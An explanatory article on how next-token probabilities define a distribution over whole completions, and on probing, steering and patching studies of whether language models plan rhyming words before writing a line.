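# Do language models represent a distribution over whole completions before sampling, and what does sampling do to it?

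## How next-token probabilities give every whole text a probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece at a time. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the network defines a probability for every complete text it could write in reply to a prompt, including the vast majority that it will never write.

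People disagree about whether a language model represents its probability distribution over whole texts. The distribution may be only a quantity that a mathematician can calculate from outside, with no role in the model's computation. Or the network may represent some of it internally, in which case it might already represent the rhyme that ends a line of verse when it produces the line's first word. The method of picking the next word also matters, since some methods preserve the distribution and others distort it badly. Both questions rely on a small amount of probability theory.

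### Tokens and the generation loop

The pieces of text that a model reads and writes are called tokens. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens, the vocabulary, by a method called byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates the method with the string "abcababc". The most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab", so the method adds a new symbol, "d", for that pair, and the string becomes "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", which is replaced by "e", giving "ede". On a large body of English text, the method starts with about a hundred characters and produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most common words become single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. The vocabulary also needs an end-of-text token to mark where a text stops. A completion is everything the model writes after the prompt, up to that token.

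A language model generates text one token at a time. The network passes the text so far through its layers, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token position. From the final layer's hidden state at the last position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which is the network's final output. A separate procedure draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. This repeats until the procedure draws the end-of-text token.

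Bunescu's lecture slides, *Language Modeling Architectures*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for". The network assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If sampling picks "all", the network runs again on the longer text and now assigns 0.77 to "the".

The randomness comes from drawing tokens, which happens outside the network. The network computes the same probabilities for a given text whichever token is then drawn, and the draw adds only that token to the input for the next step. Baptista and colleagues therefore treat picking tokens as a separate procedure, usually called decoding, which can be random or follow a fixed rule such as always taking the most probable token.

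### The chain rule

Write p(B | A) for the probability of B given A. In the example above, the chance that the text goes on with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

p(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Multiplying next-token probabilities to get the probability of a whole text is an application of the chain rule of probability. All the probabilities here are conditional on the prompt, which the notation omits, and the last factor for a complete text is the probability of the end-of-text token. The products for all completions of a prompt make up the sequence distribution. This distribution is part of the model's definition, not an estimate or a theory of what the model does. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out that modern language models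 are defined by this product, with the trained network supplying the factors.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge stock of existing text, also uses this product. Developers adjust the network to make the training texts as probable as possible. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the objective for a whole text splits into one term per token. Baptista and colleagues derive next-token training by starting with the mismatch between two distributions over entire sequences and breaking it down into next-token terms. These models learn only to predict the next token, as is often said, and the log probabilities of those predictions add up to a score for the whole text.

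The rule also runs backwards. Start from the sequence distribution and ask how likely a completion is to begin with a certain stretch of text. The answer is the total probability of all the completions that begin that way, which Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, call the prefix probability. A next-token probability is then a ratio:

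p(next token | text so far) = p(completion begins with the text so far plus that token) / p(completion begins with the text so far)

At the first position the denominator is one, because no tokens come before it, so the probability of a first token is the summed probability of every completion that starts with it. Multiplying the ratios along a text cancels each numerator against the next denominator, which leaves only the probability of the whole text. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses this cancellation to show that each distribution over sequences corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa, so either can be derived from the other.

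Next-token probabilities can also be calculated from the probabilities of whole completions. Suppose a model completes the prompt "From the bowl she took" with "a pear" with probability 0.45, "an apple" with 0.30, "a plum" with 0.15 and "an old pear" with 0.10 (the numbers are invented). The probability that the next token is "an" is the sum over all completions that begin with "an", which is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, even though the noun has not been generated yet. Once "an" has been generated, "apple" has probability 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

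A model could put 0.40 on "an" for no reason, without anticipating the word "apple", and still satisfy the identity, because the probabilities of all the texts that continue from "an" would still sum to 0.40. Something like foresight becomes relevant only when the 0.40 also has to match how often people write "an" in that spot. Whether a model's hidden states contain the noun at that moment is a question for experiments, such as those on rhyming couplets discussed below.

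### Where the total goes, and how many completions there are

The probabilities of all finite completions should add up to one, but they fall short if there is some chance that generation never stops. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two letters, a and b. Until the first b, each step has a 0.7 chance of adding an a, 0.2 of adding a b and 0.1 of stopping. After a b, only more b's can follow, so the text never ends. The only finite texts are therefore runs of a's, and their probabilities (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.7² × 0.1 + ...) add up to 1/3. The other 2/3 is the probability of an endless string. Giving the end-of-text token a nonzero probability at every step doesn't always prevent this. In another of the paper's examples, that probability shrinks so fast that the finite texts total only about 0.70.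 Du and colleagues prove that for transformer language models, the design behind today's chatbots, the probabilities of finite texts always add up to one.

The distribution is too large to write out as a list, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred tokens. Scoring one text takes little compute, since it only requires multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Probabilities that depend on many texts can be much harder to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". If the rest of the text were already there, the next-token distribution would give this probability directly. From the start of the text, the exact answer requires a sum over all the texts that end in "love", and the number of terms grows exponentially with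 length.

The same problem affects practical questions, such as how probable an answer is. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) defines the probability of an answer as the summed probability of all the strings that express it. For "Paris is the capital of", those are all the wordings that mean France. In practice, researchers sample completions and count how many express the answer. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues) compares sentences by their likely continuations, and found that 10 to 20 sampled continuations per sentence were enough to approximate the distance between two sentences. A sample that small can capture the bulk of a distribution, but it will usually miss a completion with a probability of one in a thousand.

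### Five poems

Suppose a model can produce only five texts in response to the prompt "Write a very short poem". The first word is "Rain" with probability 0.6 or "Moon" with probability 0.4. After "Rain" there are three equally likely second words, and after "Moon" there are two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The second word determines the rest of the poem, so every later token, including the end-of-text token, has probability 1.

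| Poem | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole poem | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain A: "Rain on the roof" | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Rain B: "Rain by morning" | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Rain C: "Rain again" | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Moon A: "Moon over water" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.47 |
| Moon B: "Moon under ice" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 4.64 |

Multiplying the probabilities across a row applies the chain rule, as in 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Conversely, adding the probabilities of the three poems that begin with "Rain" gives 0.6, the probability of "Rain" as the first word. The most probable poem doesn't begin with the most probable first word, which will matter a good deal for decoding methods other than plain sampling.

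We can use the last column to compute entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The three Rain poems together contribute 0.6 × 2.32 = 1.39 bits, Moon A contributes 0.36 × 1.47 = 0.53, and Moon B contributes 0.04 × 4.64 = 0.19, for a total of 2.11 bits. Five equally likely poems would give an entropy of 2.32 bits, and a model that always wrote the same poem would have an entropy of zero.

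Because probabilities multiply along a text, surprisals add, so entropy can be split by position. Here the first word accounts for 0.97 bits. The second accounts for 1.58 bits after "Rain" and 0.47 after "Moon", a weighted average of 1.14. Re and colleagues use this split to estimate entropy for real models, where the table is too large to fill in. The plain method samples completions and averages their surprisals. Their method replaces each sampled token's surprisal with the average over all tokens possible at that point, using probabilities the network has already computed. Across entropy and several related measures, this was as precise as the plain method with up to 17 times as many samples.

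### Three senses of "represent"

Does the imaginary model represent the five poems before it writes one? That depends on which of three claims the word "represent" stands for.

The weakest claim is that the sequence distribution is *defined*, meaning that the next-token rule fixes it. This holds for every language model and needs no experiment. It holds even for the two-letter example from Du and colleagues, a table of a few numbers that depends only on the last letter and does not plan its strings. The distribution can still be worth studying for its own sake. Liu and colleagues identify a sentence's meaning, for a given model, with the distribution of its continuations, and they find that the resulting similarities largely agree with human judgments. They add that a model can represent sentences in this way even when the representation isn't explicit in its activations. In the terms used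 here, their result is about a defined distribution, which they studied by sampling from the model without examining its activations.

A stronger claim is that the distribution is *encoded* in the hidden states, meaning that anyone with access to those states can read the distribution from them. The hidden state of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model of moderate size, has 4,096 numbers at each layer and position, which is too few to hold a separate entry for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ completions. It might instead hold a summary of the distribution, or a fact that most completions share, such as the word a line will end on or the answer an argument will reach.

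The mathematics gives some reason to expect summaries of this kind, but it doesn't prove that networks encode them. Blondel and colleagues show that if a score for whole texts determines the sequence distribution, the matching next-token score for each candidate token must include a term that pools the scores of all possible continuations after it. A network that got every next-token probability exactly right would therefore have to produce that term at each step from the text so far alone. They take this as a reason to think that next-token prediction is compatible with looking ahead. But their equivalence holds for idealised functions that can fit any data perfectly, and as they acknowledge, it leaves out the errors that real networks make in approximation and training. It also doesn't show whether the pooling happens during training or as the network writes. A network could have learned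 from its training data that "an" is right 40 per cent of the time after a certain kind of phrase, and then give that probability without computing anything about apples.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the encoded information, meaning that the information causally affects what the model writes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion because it doesn't help explain anything. For whole completions, the second criterion is the one that matters, because a hidden state's summary of future text would be of little interest if it didn't affect what the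 model writes.

### Probes, steering and patching

To show that a language model's hidden states encode a property, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from those states. They run the language model on many texts, record the hidden state at some layer and position, and label each recording with the property, such as the word that eventually ended the line. They then train the probe, often a linear formula, on some of the recordings. If it can predict the labels of the rest, the hidden states contain information about the property.

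A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A probe can predict from the network's activations whether a square is black, white or empty, but it might be doing so from information that the network doesn't use. This is why *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's result as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could be using.

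To test whether a model uses a property encoded in its hidden state, researchers change that state partway through a run and observe the output. In steering, they add a vector chosen to push the state towards a different value of the property. In patching, they replace the state, usually with one recorded at the same place in a run on another text. The essay on ChatGPT's mind gives the example of editing the model's internal representation of the word "these" from plural to singular and checking whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples". If it does, the edited feature has a causal role. In Othello-GPT, such edits changed the output as predicted.

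The two kinds of test differ greatly in practice. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks (2021)* applied both to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Swapping states between runs showed that only a few places stored the relevant information in a way that affected the answer, and this test was far more discriminating than the probes.

Interventions can also mislead. An edit can change the target property only partly, or change other properties too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes measuring how fully an edit changes the target property (completeness) and how well it leaves other properties alone (selectivity). An edit that doesn't change the model's behavior is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because later layers sometimes undo the edit's effect.

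*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the three tools together on a question close to that of whole completions. Its data come from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move among a few hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One of them endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. If an observer starts watching partway through and sees "01", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly 0. If the observer sees "10" instead, the next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The next-token distribution is the same in both cases, but the probabilities of later symbols differ because the observer's belief state differs. A belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the machine's hidden states,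 and it fixes the probabilities of the entire future.

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a related process, which generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many belief states in this process share a next-token distribution, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R², the share of variation accounted for, was 0.95) and poorly matched distances between next-token distributions (R² was 0.31). The belief states could be read only from all the layers taken together, not from the final layer alone, which just has to predict the next token.

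That toy network was trained only on this process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary language, produced while a hidden variable cycled through eight states. A linear probe could again read the ideal observer's belief state, though with more noise. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open general-purpose models with long strings generated by 40 hidden Markov models, each string using only two or three distinct letters. Probes could read the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and failed, as they should, when the researchers shuffled the labels. For two of the four families of processes, the language models' hidden states predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities could, so they held more information than predicting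 the next token required.

Balcells and colleagues then steered or overwrote the hidden states at the last ten positions to install the belief state of a different history, and the models' predictions moved to what that history would imply. Installing a random belief state had no such effect. Edits to early layers often failed because later layers restored the original, and edits in the last third of the network worked best. This is good evidence that the models use the belief state, but the next-token probabilities are part of that state, so the edits could have worked through them alone. The researchers also steered in directions that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged. They could follow the altered information through the layers, but did not resolve whether it influenced the model's predictions at later positions.

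## Rhyming couplets: is the last word chosen before the line is written?

Researchers' edits to belief states in language models may have worked only through the very next token. Rhyming couplets allow a better test because the word that completes the rhyme usually comes several tokens after the first line ends. In what researchers call improvisation, the model writes most of the second line without representing how it will end, then picks a rhyming word at the last position. In what they call planning, a hidden state at the start of the second line already represents its last word and influences the words leading up to it. An improvising model and a planning model could define exactly the same distribution over sequences, so researchers have to examine a model's internal states, not just its finished poems, to tell which it is doing.

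### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's research on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the start of a rhyming couplet. Taking the most probable token at each step, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

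The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of Claude's computation using 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace how features raised or lowered one another on the way to the output. The resulting graph describes the imitation, so they treat it as a hypothesis about Claude. They test it by turning the same features up or down in Claude itself, a form of steering.

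The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token, the line break that Claude reads before it writes the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". These fed into features that promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation.

To find out where the information mattered, the researchers turned down the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turned up a "green" feature taken from another poem, one token position at a time, and measured the probability of a different last word. Only steering at the newline had any effect. The hidden state at the newline therefore affected a token well beyond the next one, which the belief-state edits could not show.

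The same features shaped the middle of the line. The researchers traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that led to the other candidate, "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison in it. The word "like" therefore depended partly on a noun that Claude had not yet written.

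Lindsey and colleagues then injected a "rabbit" or a "green" feature at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. A couplet that began with boxes of books now ended "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". One of the successes they print ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents something closer to the animal than to the spelling.

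The injections show that Claude can use a representation of a planned word when one is present, but not how often it forms one on its own. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Claude may not always plan. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those.

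A later Anthropic tool gives similar evidence in a larger model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns a hidden state into a sentence of English. In Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the explanations for a simple couplet describe Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to end its rhyme with "rabbit". Like a probe's output, these explanations are readouts, so on their own they support the claim that the ending is encoded but don't show whether the model uses it.

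### Forward and backward planning

The rabbit experiment contains two separate findings, which Lindsey and colleagues call forward planning and backward planning. Later researchers defined both terms formally. In forward planning, an early internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, as with the final "rabbit". In backward planning, the same representation shapes the words that lead up to it, such as "like".

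*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives an example in which a model represents a later word without shaping the text before it to fit. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the word in between is "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital, so the representation doesn't shape the text leading up to "Austin". Hanna and Ameisen reserve the word "planning" for cases where the model represents a specific word or concept in advance and that representation also shapes the preceding text to fit it.

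*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also uses both terms, but requires only that an early representation encode some property of the later word. A rhyming sound such as "-ight" is enough, even if the model has not yet selected "night", "light" or "bright".

### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rabbit experiment on Claude, because its weights are private. Maar and colleagues tested the idea on 23 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using a method that doesn't require training a transcoder. The models have 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

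They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. For each pair of sounds, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the first lines for each sound and subtracted one average from the other. They used the difference as a steering vector, at a single token position, to move the model from one sound to the other. For each model and pair, they picked the layer and position where steering worked best, then generated 1,000 couplets from held-out lines.

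The vectors worked in every model. In most of them, the steered couplets ended with the new sound about as often as the unsteered couplets rhymed correctly. One first line ended with "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B normally followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A model could improvise a new last word, so the researchers also tested whether the rest of the line had been leading up to it. They took a generated second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, only the wording of the second line could lead the model back to the "-ick" sound. All the models produced the original sound more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new sound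 almost as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and already present in models with a billion parameters.

The steering position weakens the conclusion. Steering worked in every model when applied to the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with, but it worked well at the newline only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Adding an "-ight" vector to the hidden state of "wing" probably makes that position resemble one where the line had ended in "night". A model that improvised, and used the rhyme sound from that position only when it needed a last word, would also have switched to "-ight", so the change of rhyme alone doesn't distinguish planning from improvisation.

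The fill-in test is better evidence because it shows that the rhyme influenced earlier words, though that influence may reach back only a few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect to two attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Replacing the output of these two heads recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a large difference at only a few positions, usually near the end of the second line. Choosing "every" before "trick" or "sun and" before "rain" requires planning only a few words ahead, much less than composing a whole line around the word "rabbit".

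The models also seem to represent mostly a sound rather than a particular word. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to steer towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight", sampling the second line 500 times for each setting. Steering changed the frequency of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than it could change the frequency of a whole rhyme family. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

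### "An accountant"

The question in the previous section's bowl of fruit example was whether a model that writes "an" already represents "apple". Hanna and Ameisen tested almost exactly this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts were definitions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural answer is "an accountant". The model has to write the article before the noun, but the right article depends on the noun.

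All five models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Larger models did better on "an", though only the 14-billion-parameter model passed 80 per cent. Sentences about counting gave a similar result. Small models would write that there "are 1 dog" after a prompt in which all but one of a group of dogs had left. They subtracted correctly, but the number had no effect on the verb that came before it.

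The researchers then used transcoders like those used on Claude to look for the planned noun inside the models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found features for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Setting the planned noun's features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had got it right. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had got it wrong, but amplifying random features did not. The interventions hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, which makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to override it.

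The "accountant" feature evidently promotes "an" through an intermediate step. When the researchers amplified the noun's features while holding all the others fixed, most of the effect disappeared. It would have remained if the feature promoted "an" directly, by pointing in the same direction as the output for "an". These experiments are strong evidence that a model can encode and use a word one token before writing it.

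Maar and colleagues found similar effects on articles in all 23 of their models. They also tested Gemma3 27B with questions about how many keys were left after some were lost. In one example, the right answer was "are 3". Steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of runs and go on to "1" in 58 per cent. The wrong verb might have caused the wrong number, so the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering. The model then never answered "1". Steering had apparently changed the planned number as well as the verb, but this prompt was an unusually clear case. Across all the questions whose answer was three, steering changed the number only 9 per cent of the time.

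### Qwen's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen got a much less favourable result with couplets. They gave five Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on 43 topics and had them write the second lines. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

By tracing features, the researchers worked out how the larger models do this. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan and improvises most of it. Near the end of the line, features that respond to the closing words of a line of verse become active. These cause attention heads to draw on the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound are active, and to copy that sound into the second line. The sound features then stay active until the model writes a word that fits.

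Researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words leading up to it also changed more than they would from random sampling alone.

To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then asked the model to finish each while steering it towards the new sound. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often there, but it did so equally often in both. Without steering, the model finished the steered line with the original rhyme almost 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward when they write couplets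 but show little backward planning.

This result seems to conflict with that of Maar and colleagues, who found backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen-3, but both can be true because the tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before having the model fill in the last word, so even a faint hint of the rhyme in the second line could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, where the model could still get the rhyme sound from it, so a weak preparatory effect would be easy to miss. Their test measures whether preparation makes a practical difference to the rhyme, while the test by Maar and colleagues checks for any trace of preparation.

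Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over short distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active in the 14-billion-parameter model slightly before the word appeared. Turning up such features in ordinary prose sometimes produced whole phrases like "in the night", but only about a tenth of the resulting outputs contained the word, read coherently and were clearly adapted to fit it.

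They suspect that backward planning is slow to develop because pretraining text always supplies the correct next token. A model that fails to prepare for "accountant" is penalised for missing "an" but is still given "an" before it predicts the noun. A model trained on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, which might push it harder to plan.

### Reading the rhyme at the newline

The newline is the most important position for the comparison with Claude. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined it in 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and distinguished what the models encode there from what they use.

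They began with ordinary text as a control. They had models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and then trained probes on the hidden states at one position to predict the token at a later one. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token was. In prose, these probes found no general record of what the model would write eight tokens later.

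In couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the newline. Probes at the newline predicted that word far better than the matching probes did in ordinary text. They also did better than probes on the tokens that followed, even though those tokens were closer to the rhyme. The newline's advantage over the first word of the second line grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen model and the largest Llama model.

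Ma and Rui point out that this isn't necessarily planning. If attention heads copy the sound of the last word onto the newline, a probe will find it there even if the model never uses it later. The same doubt applies to probes that predict properties of whole responses.

They settled it by patching hidden states between the first lines in each of five pairs, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". If the model followed the "fright" line with a rhyme for "fear", the patched state must have supplied the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the newline at layer 33 redirected 0.63 of the lines, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.78. No other model showed a clear effect at the newline. When the researchers replaced the states at all layers at once, the contrast between the largest models was stark:

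| Model | Redirected by patching the last word of line one | Redirected by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the newline partway through the layers. Patching that word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, where patching the newline begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which account for about 90 per cent of the newline's effect. In the other models, later words draw on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. A probe can also read the rhyme at the newline in those models, but they don't use it there.

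The sample was small, with only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 between pairs. A check with steering vectors, which used much more data, gave similar results for the three largest models. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also include the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch can't have worked by changing those words. But this means the experiment can't show whether the newline influences how a line opens, which is where the planning in Claude was most striking.

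More importantly, Ma and Rui counted a line as redirected if it ended in any word with the new sound. A model that copied the instruction "rhyme with fear" to the newline would pass this test without having picked a specific word. Maar and colleagues' weaker results for "night" and "light" suggest that even Gemma-3-27B has only partly settled on a word by the newline.

### Small models and a corrected replication

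Several attempts to reproduce the rabbit result in small models have failed. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed to the later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word from the output. They found no such feature for this line. Features for the rhyming sound and for the idea of compulsion ("had to grab") combined only at the final position, where they produced "habit".

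The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In a task that required sorting a list by the second entry of each item, it wrote a comma after the list's name because it was about to specify that entry, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead. A model that fails to plan a rhyme may therefore still plan in other tasks.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) at first seemed to replicate the finding about the newline. Jacopin studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and used "prolepsis" to mean early commitment to an outcome that later layers don't correct. One test prompt was a four-line verse that broke off after "And found a hidden passage", just before a word that should rhyme with "about". He suppressed the features for that sound and injected a feature for "around" at each of the 31 token positions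 in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 when he did this at any position but the last, where it rose to 0.457.

Jacopin's steering worked only at the last token of the prompt, when just the rhyme word remained to be written. Steering Claude also worked at only one position, but that was the line break, with the whole line still to write. A model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would produce the spike Jacopin found. In July 2026 he added a correction stating that his position is not the same as Anthropic's, and that later experiments had found the newline to have no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

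*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a larger set of such tests on small open models, with 444 pairs of rhymes and 8,640 lines. No intervention at the newline shifted the rhyme at any strength, although the same interventions worked just before the rhyme word. At the newline, they almost completely determined the next token, but their effect faded before the end of the line. An intervention there can therefore change what the model writes immediately without changing any plan for the ending.

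The paper acknowledges that a plan might exist in a form its transcoders can't detect. It also suggests that planning at the newline may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku's size, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each group changed and what it counted as success.

| Study | Models | Where they intervened | What had to change | Outcome |
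|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | The last word, to a specific word | 70% across 25 poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word of line one, or newline | The rhyme sound | Last word: all models. Newline: clear only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of line one | The rhyme sound, and the fit of the line to it | Sound: about 40% in the larger models. Fit: no improvement |
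| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of line one, or newline | The rhyme sound | Newline: only Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Every token of the prompt | The next word | Only the token just before the rhyme |

"Universal" planning, as Maar and colleagues use the term, requires only that information about the first line's rhyme affect later words, including some before the last word of the second line. That seems well established. Almost all the evidence that models choose a specific last word before starting the second line, and build the line around it, comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

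Model size alone doesn't explain which open models resemble Claude, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline and the much smaller Gemma2 9B does. The way models split text into tokens is another possible cause. In Ma and Rui's prompts, Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, whereas Gemma keeps them separate. But Gemma also stood out in the study by Maar and colleagues, and the first lines they print have no comma at the end. Ma and Rui leave open what is special about Gemma-3-27B.

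A model may lose nothing by leaving the newline unused, because its attention heads can still read the last word of the first line at any point in the second. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only the newline or only that word in Gemma3 27B, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed when they blocked both, so even in this model the newline is one of two routes for the same information.

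### What two candidates amount to

The most suggestive sign in the Claude experiment that models represent a distribution over completions is that "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. The hidden state held an alternative that Claude didn't write, much as a model solving a path-finding puzzle might represent routes it doesn't take.

If the last word varies between samples, it was not fully chosen before the line was written, even in a model that plans. Claude computes the hidden state at the newline from the prompt alone, before writing any of the second line, so that state is the same whether the line is sampled once or 500 times. If some samples end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", the state can't have decided between them, though it can make one ending likelier. The ending also depends on the tokens sampled along the way. For example, "like a" favours "rabbit", while "a powerful"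 favours "habit".

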